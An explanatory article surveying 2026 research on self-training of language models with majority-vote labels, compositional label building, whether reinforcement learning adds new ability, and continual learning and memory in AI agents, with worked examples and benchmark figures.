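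After training on each test's questions without the answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, improved its accuracy from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems for strong high-school students. Its accuracy also rose from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a broader set of 500 mathematics problems, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

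Those figures compare the trained model with a frozen one that answers once. Voting also improves a frozen model, so it is fairer to compare the trained model with the frozen model's majority vote over 64 answers. The trained model's single answers were, on average, right more often than that vote. On MATH-500, the trained model did almost as well as a version trained on the same questions with the true answers.

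Some of this improvement may come from shorter answers rather than better mathematics. On the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, a smaller model's average answer shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624, and its accuracy rose by 45 points. Answers were limited to 3,072 tokens, so the untrained model had probably lost many points by running out of space. On the hardest level, accuracy rose by only 17 points. Zuo and colleagues think the gain was smaller there because the model lacked the knowledge it needed to learn from harder questions.

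Voting amplifies whatever answer a model already favours. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one with probability p. The majority of three independent votes is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

The first term covers three correct votes and the second covers two. The majority is right 64.8% of the time if p is 60%, but only 35.2% of the time if p is 40%. With 101 votes, the figures are about 98% and 2%.

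If training then moves the model's accuracy to that of the vote, the next round of three votes takes it from 64.8% to 71.6%, or from 35.2% to 28.4%. On a test where half the questions start at 60% and half at 40%, average accuracy stays at 50% while the model gets steadily worse at half of the questions.

When many answers are possible, the right one can win with far less than half of the votes if the wrong ones are scattered. It can also lose to a single popular mistake. On AIME 2024, the vote initially picked the right answer for only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit" and use it to explain why training works despite bad labels. Suppose three of ten answers are 12, one is 15 (the right answer), and the other six are wrong and all different. The vote picks 12, but those six still correctly earn nothing.

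This explanation is incomplete. In the example, 60% of the rewards are correct, but only wrong answers earn a positive reward, so training on this problem will make the model more likely to answer 12. A high share of rewards can therefore be correct even when training makes a wrong answer more likely. Any improvement has to come from problems where the vote is right or from skills that carry over between problems.

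### Wrong majorities and vanishing answers

A vote can go wrong for two reasons, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate mathematically. Sometimes the model favours the right answer, but an unlucky sample gives a different majority. At other times, the model really does favour a wrong answer. For a two-way question, let B be 1 if the model's favourite answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let V be the chance that a sample's majority differs from the favourite. The chance of a wrong label is then

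B + (1 − 2B)V.

With m votes, V is at most exp(−2m(p − ½)²), so it shrinks rapidly as votes are added. The error therefore shrinks towards zero if the favourite is right, but if the favourite is wrong, the error is 1 − V and grows towards 1. At p = 40%, three votes give a wrong label 64.8% of the time, and 101 votes do so about 98% of the time. We cannot tell from the votes alone whether a confident answer is correct.

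Wang and colleagues observed this on AIME 2025 with a model of 1.5 billion parameters that initially answered 0.8% of questions correctly. During training, the share of votes for the leading answer rose almost to 100%, but nearly all the labels remained wrong, and accuracy fell to zero. On 1,351 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, the same model's accuracy fell from 39.5% to 10.9%, while that of a larger model from the same family rose from 72.4% to 76.1%. A middle-sized model's accuracy fell from 53.6% to 46.0%, so a model can get worse even when it starts with more than half of its answers right.

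Their own method makes smaller updates when the vote is close. It matched or beat the best existing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test. It raised the small model's score on MMLU-Pro mathematics to 45.3%, but accuracy on AIME 2025 still collapsed. The collapse fits the analysis, since smaller updates on close votes can't correct a large wrong majority.

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems through training. Across three models and two tests, the models could already solve 44.5% of the problems and continued to do so. They got worse at 21.6% and learned to solve only 0.7% that they could not solve at all before. The ratio of worsened to newly solved problems, about 31 to 1, leaves out gains on problems that the models could sometimes solve before and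 now solve more often. A rising average can hide large losses. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, got worse at 53.8% of the problems in MATH-500 while its overall score rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Qwen3-4B, a stronger model, got worse at only 0.8%.

On the MATH-500 problems that Llama ended up getting wrong, the right answer won nearly 58% of the votes early in training but almost none by the last third. Lin and colleagues call the early period, when the right answer can still win, the extinction window. Once a wrong answer took over, the model rarely recovered, because the right answer had become too uncommon to earn a reward.

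They found that the share of problems whose winning answer changes from one training step to the next is a warning sign that needs no labels. This share typically rises early, then falls as the votes settle, and accuracy drops afterwards. Their method uses this share to reduce rewards while the winner keeps changing, give a small reward to any runner-up with at least a quarter of the votes, and skip many updates on problems where a once-contested answer has become dominant. On AIME 2025, it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B to 24.1%, compared with 15.6% for ordinary test-time reinforcement learning. In Llama, it reduced the share of problems that got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%.

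Self-training can go further with an outside check on the answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes using a tool to check them, so that a wrong answer is not necessarily reinforced just because it is common. Without such a check, a model that trains on its users' questions will reinforce its most common response to every prompt, including harmful ones.

### Building labels from easier parts

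Some hard problems consist of easier ones. A model that can't find its way through five connected rooms may still be able to cross each room separately. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, use such parts to make labels for problems that the model can't yet solve whole. Their algorithm starts with a model that has learned the easy problems and repeats these steps:

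1. Choose a harder problem, along with a plan for dividing it into parts.
2. Have the current model answer each part, using earlier answers where later parts need them.
3. Combine the answers with a rule to make a label for the whole problem.
4. Discard the example if a filter finds a likely fault.
5. Train the model to answer the whole problems directly, mixing in easy problems so that it doesn't forget them.

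In their notation, f*(x) is the correct answer to a problem x, π is the plan that divides x into parts x₁ to x_m, and A is the combining rule. The rule is valid for that problem if

A(π, f*(x₁), …, f*(x_m)) = f*(x),

which means that correct answers to the parts give the correct answer to the whole.

Shin and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with small models of 14.2 million parameters.

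| Task | Starting problems | Hardest problems | Combining rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a route through a grid | 1 room | 13 rooms | Join the routes through the rooms with the moves along the corridors |
| Add two numbers | 3 to 7 digits | 23 digits | Add blocks of digits separately and write the results side by side |
| Find the longest run of one symbol | 6 to 10 symbols | 83 symbols | Split the string in two and keep the longer run |

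On all three tasks, the models learned to solve problems well beyond their starting range. When they instead labelled whole problems with their own direct answers, they improved little or not at all on grids and addition. Both versions followed the same schedule of harder problems, so the comparison isolates the benefit of better labels.

A simple bound explains the advantage. If ε is the share of labels that involve at least one wrong part, and ξ is the share that would be wrong even if every part were right, then the share of wrong labels is at most ε + ξ. For example, a model might get 2% of single rooms wrong, but 60% of five-room grids wrong when it answers directly. If the joining rule is valid, labels made by joining its single-room answers are wrong for at most 10% of those grids.

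Errors on individual parts limit this advantage. On the grid task, a model that started with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms averaged 80.9% on grids of 2 to 13 rooms, while a model that started at 79.9% averaged only 19.4%. A moderate difference in single-room accuracy leads to a very large difference in the quality of labels for long problems. If errors in different rooms were independent, the better model would get all 13 rooms right about 92% of the time and the weaker one about 5%.

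An invalid rule for combining answers causes errors even when every part is right. Splitting 1160 + 2245 into two-digit blocks gives 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105. Joining these gives 33105, but the correct total is 3405, because the 1 in 105 should carry into the next block. Without a filter, accuracy on addition rose and then fell. After Shin and colleagues filtered out sums with a carry between blocks, the model kept improving. It also learned to solve those sums, probably because it had seen carries inside blocks.

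Removing bad labels can also leave gaps in what a model learns. The strings 01111 and 11200 have longest runs of four and two, but joined together they contain six 1s in a row. The rule takes the longer of the two runs and wrongly gives four. Discarding such examples removes the wrong labels, but it also leaves the model with no examples in which the run crossing the join is longer than any run in either half. The models scored well overall on this task, but with or without the filter, their accuracy fell almost to zero when the crossing run was three symbols longer than the longest run in either half.

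The method also worked on more realistic tasks, with similar limits. In one, a model with 2 billion parameters learned to chain text-processing commands. It trained on chains of up to four commands and also improved on chains of five and six. On chains of two to six commands, it got 88% right if all the commands had appeared in its training chains, but 46% if none had, even though it had practised every command individually. In another task, models answered questions that required several facts, such as when the person who issued a certain proclamation died. In the first round, 45% of labels were correct for a model with 2 billion parameters and 65% for one with 9 billion, and the smaller model improved least.

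People supplied the plans and combining rules in these experiments. The models needed someone who knew how to divide the hard problems into parts, though they did not need the answers to those problems. Shin and colleagues leave open how a model could discover this structure for itself.

### Performance on other tests

A model can improve at the problems it practises and get worse elsewhere. Zuo and colleagues found that test-time reinforcement learning on one test also raised scores on the others. However, three of their four tests were in mathematics, and they compared the results only with a frozen model.

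In *Better, Faster*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) turned to more distant subjects and studied why self-training often fails on hard questions, using known answers to filter the model's solutions. Qwen2.5-7B attempted about 8,300 medical questions ten times each and failed more than 500 of them every time. Most of the solutions that passed the filter were for easy questions, and many were repetitive.

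The method recovers some failed attempts. If a model mentions the right answer partway through and then reasons its way to a wrong one, the method cuts the text off at the right answer and has the model finish from there. It also discards correct solutions whose steps are too alike. It can't help with a question if no attempt contains the right answer.

They compared this with IRPO, an existing method that trains a model to prefer its correct solutions to its incorrect ones. They trained each model on one subject for three rounds, then tested it on another. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

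| Method | Training subject | Test | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRPO | School mathematics | Medicine | 52.63 | 48.39 | 41.32 |
| New method | School mathematics | Medicine | 53.49 | 53.57 | 53.47 |
| IRPO | Medicine | Graduate science | 23.66 | 22.55 | 22.54 |
| New method | Medicine | Graduate science | 28.79 | 31.70 | 34.60 |

IRPO lost 11 points on medicine, but its score on school mathematics rose from 91.43% to 91.87%. A developer who tested the model only on mathematics would have missed the drop in medicine.

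The rise from 28.79% to 34.60% is evidence that better-chosen training solutions can help in another subject. It is weaker evidence that training on harder problems carries over, because the new method changed several things at once and no control model continued training on easy questions alone for the same time. IRPO's results on the graduate science test are no better than chance, which is 25% because each question has four options.

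### An audit with an untrained model

Counting the problems a model gains and loses reveals changes that an average hides, but the counts are also noisy. Xu and colleagues measured that noise in *Phantom Gains* by giving a frozen copy of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, every test they gave the trained versions.

They kept a ledger for each problem. At the start and after each of three training rounds, they drew 128 answers to the problem and calculated the share that was right. A problem counted as solved if the share was at least 59% and as unsolved if it was below 41%. Between those limits it kept its previous status, so small fluctuations did not count as changes. They then used the ledger to sort each problem into one of seven classes, such as learned, corrupted (solved at first but not at the end) or oscillating.

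The false gains and losses that Xu and colleagues found with one answer per problem came mainly from the server. A server that handles many requests together can return different answers to the same question, even when the model always picks its most likely next word. The frozen model switched between right and wrong on 16 of 200 problems when the server handled 64 requests at a time, and on 4 when it handled one at a time.

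They also tested a common measure of new ability, "expansion". A problem counts as expanded if the original model never solves it in a fixed number of attempts and the trained model solves it at least once. The frozen model failed to solve 25 problems from AIME 2025 and 2026 in 128 attempts at each. In a second set of 128 attempts, it solved 7 of the 25, each exactly once. The measure would therefore count 28% of these problems as expanded, even though the model received no training between the two sets.

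Chance explains this. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt can already solve it occasionally, but it will fail 128 attempts in a row about 28% of the time. If it does, it still has about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128 attempts.

Requiring two correct answers instead of one removed all seven false expansions in that comparison, but not in every comparison. Across the 110 ordered pairs of the study's 11 separate evaluations of the untrained model, 5.8% of the problems that the model had not reached still counted as expansion under the stricter rule. Xu and colleagues therefore combined the 11 evaluations into a baseline of 1,408 attempts per problem and tested statistically whether a trained model solved each problem more often than the untrained model had. When they held out each untrained evaluation in turn and tested it the same way, they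 found no false gains.

Next, they compared three kinds of self-training with distillation, which trains a model on the output of a stronger one. The stronger model was gpt-oss-120b, and they kept only the solutions that reached the known answer. All versions drew on the same set of practice problems, none of which appeared in the tests, and the versions that imitated solutions trained on similar numbers of solutions. The table shows results on the 60 AIME problems, and its last column covers the 22 that the untrained model solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts.

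| Source of training signal | Change in accuracy, by run (points) | Rarely solved problems improved, by run |
|---|---|---|
| Own solutions, majority vote | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Own solutions, known answers | +1.8 | 2 |
| Majority vote as a reward | +1.6 | 1 |
| Stronger model's solutions | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 10, 11, 8 |
| No training | – | 0 |

Distillation improved 8 to 11 of the rarely solved problems, while self-training improved 0 to 2. Distillation also raised overall accuracy more than self-training did, but it still had an extra benefit on the rarely solved problems after a statistical model accounted for that overall gain. The probability that this extra benefit was due to chance was below 1 in 100 million.

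Self-training also made the model worse at some problems. Xu and colleagues measured this on 1,163 problems near the limit of the model's ability, where losses would be easiest to see. Training on solutions with known answers corrupted 106 of them, and training on majority-vote solutions corrupted 88. When they tested the frozen model the same number of times, 8 problems typically appeared corrupted. More than half of the losses in each trained model were larger than any change in the frozen one. Average accuracy still rose by 5.6 points in the run that corrupted 106 problems.

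When the vote served as a reward, as in test-time reinforcement learning, all three runs in this comparison ended with the model repeating itself endlessly. In one run, the vote's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 85.1% during the collapse, while the share of test answers that exceeded the length limit rose from 47% to 96%. A developer who accepted updates based on the vote's accuracy would have accepted the ones that ruined the model.

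The study does not settle whether training produced entirely new ability. The untrained model never solved 10 of the 22 rare problems in 1,408 attempts. Over three runs, distillation improved performance on 5 of those 10 and majority-vote training on 2, a difference that could easily be chance. The rest of distillation's advantage came from problems that the untrained model could already solve, though rarely.

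The training was also short, with three rounds and about 270 updates to a small set of added weights. Xu and colleagues conclude only that this amount of self-training did not expand the model's ability. They used one family of models, and they selected the 1,163 problems to make losses visible, so a normal mix of problems would probably show a lower rate of damage. The study doesn't show whether distillation does less harm than self-training, because the distilled models copied their teacher's long-winded style and often ran out of space before reaching an answer.

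### Sharpening or new ability

Researchers disagree about whether such training gives a model new abilities or makes it use its existing ones more reliably, an effect called sharpening. A common test is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If training only sharpens a model, the trained version should score higher than the original when each gets one attempt, but the original should catch up when both get many.

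Suppose the original model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 5%. Training raises the success rate on A to 90% and lowers it on B to zero, so the average success rate with one attempt rises from 12.5% to 45%. With 64 attempts, the original model almost certainly solves A and has about a 96% chance of solving B, while the trained model can solve only A. The trained model is better for anyone who needs a single answer, but it can solve fewer problems.

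*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found this pattern in models rewarded for answers that a program could check. The range of problems they could solve often narrowed during training, and the original models could already produce the solutions that the trained ones used. Distillation did add new ways of reasoning. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, got a similar result when a model with 4 billion parameters trained on its own verified solutions to small programming puzzles. The trained model did better than the original with 8 attempts, but the original did better with 64 in all four training runs. Gains also slowed from round to round.

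Reinforcement learning can stop improving a model at the limit of what it can already do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that if all of a model's attempts at a problem are wrong, there is no successful reasoning to reward. The model therefore learns least from the problems that most require new reasoning. The paper argues that a curriculum, which controls the problems a model sees during training, can take it beyond this limit.

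Longer training may also add new ability. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters got right only after training. The original model could solve all of them within 64 attempts, which supports sharpening. But the researchers also found that sustained training brought a modest real gain in reasoning, on top of a much larger gain from giving answers in the right format. *Phantom Gains* acknowledges 2025 work by Liu and others arguing that prolonged training expands what a model can do.

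Some of the strongest evidence for new ability comes from Shin and colleagues. They took a small model that had learned to apply chains of one and two operations to a string of letters, and gave it chains of five. With reinforcement learning alone, the model never produced a correct chain, so it had nothing to learn from. They then briefly trained another copy on labels built by combining its answers to the separate operations, though only 77% of these labels were correct for the whole chain. After that, the copy improved steadily under the same reinforcement learning, with half as much generated text. It learned to solve problems the model had never solved in many attempts, partly because people had told it how the operations fit together.

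Another way past the limit is to let a program supply the labels. In *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters invented its own problems, and an interpreter, a program that runs code, computed the correct answers. The model's accuracy on a new exam roughly doubled. In two earlier versions of the project, most of the apparent gain came from the model getting used to the format of the test questions, and disappeared when the researchers asked the questions in a neutral way. Three other versions trained the model on its own verified reasoning or with rewards and penalties. On six types of problem outside their training, accuracy went from 41.0% to 44.8% in one version, 44.1% to 42.4% in another, and 44.2% to 44.1% in the third. None met the standard for success that the researchers had set in advance.

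## Learning across a sequence of changing tasks

A model that trains itself on harder mathematics still handles only one kind of problem, while systems in long use must handle a series of different ones. For example, a factory introduces new products, or a programming assistant moves from one company's code to another's. Continual learning means learning from such a sequence of tasks or data sources while keeping earlier abilities.

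A system can keep its experience in two places. Training stores it in the model's weights, the numbers that determine the model's answers. The system can also leave the weights fixed and store its experience outside the model, for example in a file of notes that the model reads before its next task.

### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Training on a new task changes weights that earlier tasks also depend on. Suppose a model has a single weight w and predicts y = w × x. The examples in task A fit w = 2, and those in task B fit w = 5. If the model trains on A and then on B, it ends with w = 5 and gets A wrong, because training on B did not penalise errors on A. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) traces its discovery to work on neural networks in 1989.

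The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes stored examples from old tasks into the training on new ones. Replay works only if the model can handle both tasks at once. With equal numbers of similar examples from A and B, the one-weight model would settle on w = 3.5, which is wrong for both. A network with more weights could learn both rules if the input showed which task it came from. Replay can also do harm if B's rule has permanently replaced A's, because the model keeps training on outdated answers.

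Other methods penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, as EATA does during use, or give each task its own part of the network. According to *Physical AI*, separate modules protect earlier learning but need storage and a way to choose the right module, while shared weights let one task help another but risk interference.

A network can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things. Many networks are built from units that output zero whenever the weighted sum of their inputs is negative. If training makes a unit's sum negative for every example, the unit always outputs zero. Small changes to its weights then have no effect on the error, so gradient descent stops adjusting it. As this happens to more units, fewer are left to learn the next task. Replay doesn't necessarily prevent this, and a developer who tests only old tasks won't notice it.

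### Forward and backward transfer

To measure how tasks affect each other, researchers test a model on every task after each stage of training. Let R(i, j) be its accuracy on task j after it has trained on tasks 1 to i, let b(j) be the accuracy of an untrained model on task j, and let T be the number of tasks. Then

backward transfer = Σ [R(T, j) − R(j, j)] / (T − 1), for j from 1 to T − 1,

forward transfer = Σ [R(j − 1, j) − b(j)] / (T − 1), for j from 2 to T.

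Backward transfer is the average change in performance on earlier tasks by the end of the sequence, so a negative value means forgetting. Forward transfer is the average gain on a task from training on earlier ones, measured before the model trains on that task. Here is an invented example with three tasks.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| After task 1 | 90 | 30 | 20 |
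| After task 2 | 70 | 92 | 40 |
| After task 3 | 60 | 85 | 94 |

Accuracy fell by 30 points on task 1 and 7 on task 2, so backward transfer is −18.5. The head starts were 20 points on task 2 and 30 on task 3, so forward transfer is +25.

Backward and forward transfer can each be misleading on their own. *In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning* (2026) compared several methods on three sets of images. One method, LwF, had the best backward transfer on every set (+0.1, +0.3 and −3.9 points), but its final accuracy was at most 24.2%. It had little to forget because it had barely learned the new classes. Forward transfer depended mostly on the images. Across methods, it was about 11 to 13 points for pictures of clothing and between −5.7 and +1.5 points for handwritten digits.

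A head start before training may also disappear once training begins. Suppose a fresh model trained only on task 3 in the example would have reached 95. The experienced model reached 94, so its earlier tasks did not help in the end, despite the 30-point head start. *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* (2026) therefore defines forward transfer as what earlier experience adds when the amount of data from the new task is fixed. It gives three conditions for a benefit: the new task must leave room for improvement, something must preserve the earlier experience, and that experience must come from a suitable task.

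*Continual Learning of Dynamical Systems in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), which trained networks to reproduce the motion of mathematical systems, shows the need for a suitable task. Reusing earlier learning gave a better balance between accuracy and the amount of network needed when the tasks were four versions of one system with different settings, but it gave no clear advantage when they were four different systems. *InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for detecting defects in a changing range of industrial products, also found that results depended on how the task sequence was built as well as on the type of detector.

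Robot grasping is a positive example. In *Continual Learning for 6-DoF Grasp Synthesis via Experience and Demonstrations* (2026), a simulated robot adapted to toy categories and household objects one after another. After it adapted to airplanes, its average success rate on the nine other new categories rose from 94.8% to 96.8%. Almost half of that rise came from bowls, which went from 88.6% to 96.3%. The robot forgot little about its original training objects, on which its success rate was 98.1% before and 97.8% after.

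The nine categories were new to the robot, as a test of carry-over requires, but the test compared the adapted robot with the same robot before it adapted. More practice on the original objects might have helped too. Giving both models the same amount of data from the new task does not solve this problem, because the experienced model has still had more data overall. *Physical AI* calls for comparisons with matched experience and repeated tests on new and old tasks.

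Factories rarely have such a control. A 2026 study at the engineering company Bosch covered 25 product configurations over five years and reported cost indicators more than 40% lower than the baselines'. Because the study compared one way of handling the changes with others, it can show that a method copes better with new products, but not that the method did better because the products changed.

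### Memory outside the model

Many recent systems are agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps, using tools such as a command line. An agent can learn without changing its weights by using the text in its context, which is the limited amount of text the model can read at once. The simplest memory keeps the whole record of earlier work in the context, which is called in-context learning. Other systems let the model keep notes, or search a store of past experience for a few relevant items. With these methods, new experience can't overwrite the weights, but it competes with old experience for space and attention, and a stored lesson is useless if the agent doesn't retrieve it when needed.

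*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents on sequences of problems in six domains. The problems in each domain share a structure that an agent can't know beforehand but can discover as it works. Two or three specialists checked that each domain was realistic and that experience should help. The table's last column gives the gain from memory for the best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context, calculated from published scores.

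| Domain | Problems | What an agent can discover | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | Growth rates and the effect of prices | 71% |
| Answering questions from a database | 40 | Obscure column names and units | 25% |
| Monitoring radio signals | 90 | Channels that are often silent | 24% |
| Fixing software bugs | 19 | The layout of two code collections | 23% |
| Estimating survival from an invented disease | 20 | Causes shared by five biased studies | 7% |
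| Playing poker | 120 | Each opponent's fixed strategy | 3% |

A high score alone could come from a model that was good at the task from the start. Asawa and colleagues therefore ran each system a second time without memory, resetting it before every problem. If r_m is the average score with memory, r_0 the average without it and r_max the highest possible average, then

gain = (r_m − r_0) / (r_max − r_0).

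On the database questions, an agent scores higher for a correct answer if it makes fewer exploratory queries first. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, averaged 0.55 out of 1 with memory and 0.205 without. Its gain, the share of the possible improvement achieved with memory, was therefore 0.346/0.795, or 43.6%.

The best system gained an average of 25.4% across the six domains. Nearly half of that came from the sales forecasts, where later problems reuse the same growth rates and the agent can keep its earlier code. The same system gained almost nothing on poker and the disease studies.

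### Full history or selected memories

Keeping the whole history worked at least as well as most systems designed to manage memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4% with its full history and 18.2% with a notepad that it had to maintain itself. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with its full history, 7.8% with the notepad and 8.6% with ACE, which updates a set of lessons after each problem. ACE was the most expensive system, at $62.80 per run, compared with $18.40 for GPT-5.4 with its full history.

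Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning outperforms dedicated memory, but the evidence is less clear for Mem0, which extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant. With GPT-5.4, Mem0's gain was 20.2%, practically the same as the full history's. Its total score was lower (15.1% against 20.1% on a common scale), but the margins of error were 6 to 9 points, so that difference may be due to chance.

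Some forms of memory made performance much worse. Over 120 hands of poker, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (a standard unit of betting) without memory but only 115 with its own notes. Some other differences on poker are less reliable, because Asawa and colleagues ran most systems five times with memory but only once without, and their error margins leave out the uncertainty in that single run. Across the five systems that used GPT-5.4, winnings without memory ranged from about 65 to 142 big blinds. Some of that range may come from differences in how the systems worked, but small gains on poker are weak evidence that memory helped.

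The models are also no longer the newest. Other leaderboards on Snorkel AI's site include GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, but the *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard still has the original 12 systems. Some of that leaderboard's averages differ from the published ones. It lists a gain of 22.4% for Mem0 and 18.9% for GPT-5.4 with its full history, which further weakens the claim that the full history is always better.

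Newer models seem to learn more from their own notes. In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, an agent plays the opening of an obscure board game ten times, and its score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that it completes in the better of its last two attempts. Subtracting the score of an agent that gets only two attempts gives a measure of learning. In July 2026, the difference was close to zero or negative for every model tested. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained 5 objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other leading models had gained 2 or 3. Because the game stays the same, this is evidence that models can learn from experience, but it doesn't show that they benefit from change.

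### When the environment changes partway through

In the database domain, Asawa and colleagues changed the database after question 20. They added a column with updated prices but left the old column in place, so an agent that relies on its memory may run a query that still works but returns an outdated price. They also replaced one table, kept an incomplete copy of the original under a new name, and split dates into separate columns for year and month.

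Agents often held on to early mistaken beliefs, even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. Asawa and colleagues split the gain between the first problem after each change, when an agent has only its earlier experience to go on, and the remaining problems, when it has also had feedback in the new conditions. ACE and GPT-5.4 with its full history gained almost nothing on the first problems, so nearly all of their benefit came from repeated exposure to the same conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad kept the most useful knowledge across changes but adapted less well to new information.

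These first problems have little effect on the total. The database domain has only two, and one is the very first question, when the system has nothing to remember yet. A system can therefore have a high overall gain even if it handles each change badly at first.

Agents also overreacted to single results. In the sales domain, one agent decided it had predicted too many sales of a bed frame in New York, so it forecast about 230 a year with no growth. After the next score, it decided it had predicted too few and forecast a rise from 321 to 580 over five years. The true growth rates had not changed. In the disease domain, an agent instead made too little use of earlier studies. Its 15th study lacked the information that defined 28 of the 36 patient groups, so it gave all 28 the same estimates, even though those earlier studies contained relevant evidence.

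The gain metric measures recovery rather than net gain. An agent with memory has worked through up to 119 earlier hands of poker, while its control has seen none. So a positive score shows that the experience helped, but not that changes in the environment made it more helpful.

### Whether earlier tasks help later ones

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a series of 30-minute research projects, such as building a model to forecast traffic. The agent either kept its conversation and files from earlier projects or started afresh each time. The projects came from nine families, and those within a family shared some structure but needed different solutions.

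The researchers scored both the final solution and how early good solutions appeared in the half-hour. The second measure, the search score, is the average over the half-hour of the best score so far, counting zero until the first valid solution. If two agents each find only one valid solution, worth 80, one after 5 minutes and the other after 20, their search scores are about 67 and 27. The table shows how memory changed both measures for five models, on a scale from 0 to 100.

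| Model | Final score without memory | Change in final score | Change in search score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5 | −0.8 | +6.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.9 | −0.9 | +7.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +0.4 | +21.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +0.2 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +7.6 | +20.9 |

Every agent's search score rose, but only Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced much better final solutions. Agents with memory led by an average of 24 points a quarter of the way through the allotted time, but by 1.2 points at the deadline. Most of the benefit came from getting started sooner. Kimi K3 reached its first valid solution 9.2 minutes earlier with memory. After Qin and colleagues adjusted for the speed and quality of the first solution, none of the five agents had an advantage from memory.

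Most of these results come from one run with memory and one without. When the researchers repeated the comparison three times for GPT-5.6 Sol, the change in its search score varied by up to 7.14 points. The three smaller improvements could therefore be noise, but the two of about 21 points probably are not.

Qin and colleagues chose related projects, so earlier work had a fair chance of helping. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues examined how much that choice matters by comparing two kinds of task sequence across coding, research and reasoning. In connected sequences, parts of earlier solutions, evidence or procedures are useful again later, while ordinary sequences offer no such guarantee. On ordinary sequences, different memory designs gave similar results, the gains were often small, and memory sometimes made an agent worse. Differences in how well the designs learned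 were clearer on the connected sequences. A benchmark built from connected tasks can therefore show which memory works best when experience is relevant, but it probably overstates the benefit for someone whose tasks have little in common. *ContinualSkillBench*, which has five sets of 100 linked tasks in order of difficulty, found that working through them in sequence generally helped, though the benefit varied widely between models and subjects.

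*Continual Learning Exam* also links its tasks, but it tests whether agents do better when they receive feedback after a failure and can try once more. Specialists wrote 120 assignments for jobs in fields such as finance, healthcare and law. Each has five levels that build on one another, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. Across 17 systems, the second attempt raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points compared with a single attempt per level. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of assignments.

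Those figures don't show whether earlier levels helped with later ones, because agents could keep their experience in both conditions. A second attempt can succeed just because the feedback points out the error. The second attempt also lets an agent reach later levels that it otherwise wouldn't have. Measuring the effect of experience would require giving agents with and without memory the same later levels.

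*EmbodiedCLBench* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on later tasks with and without earlier practice. The agents controlled a simulated household robot by choosing actions from a list. Basic tasks, such as putting a cup on a table, took at least 6 steps, and advanced tasks took at least 12. Without practice, eight combinations of model and agent software completed an average of 8% of the advanced tasks. After practicing on two related basic tasks, they completed an average of 35% with the full record of that practice in context and 30% with a written summary of its lessons.

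This is good evidence that experience helps agents with new tasks. But most of the benefit came from one basic task, and more practice did not reliably add to it. Agents had only three spare steps on each advanced task, so they may have gained mainly by learning which actions the simulator required and in what order. Testing control agents that had practised two unrelated household tasks would help separate knowledge of the simulator from skills reused in the advanced tasks.

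*StateTune* (2026) found a smaller benefit in chip design, where an agent adjusts the settings of design software. Starting with lessons from four other chips improved the combined quality score on a new chip by about 2% over starting without them, though the paper compared only two runs of each version. Both versions used the same amount of computing time on the new chip, but the lessons had already required computing time on the other four. That extra time may not matter to a company that has to design all five chips anyway, but it does matter for deciding whether varied experience is better than more work on one chip.

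### Long sessions of ordinary tasks

An agent in everyday use also accumulates history from tasks that weren't designed to fit together. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) took two existing benchmarks and had agents work through up to 40 tasks in a single session, then compared each result with the same task done in a fresh session. One benchmark simulates a personal assistant on a phone, and the other consists of software problems.

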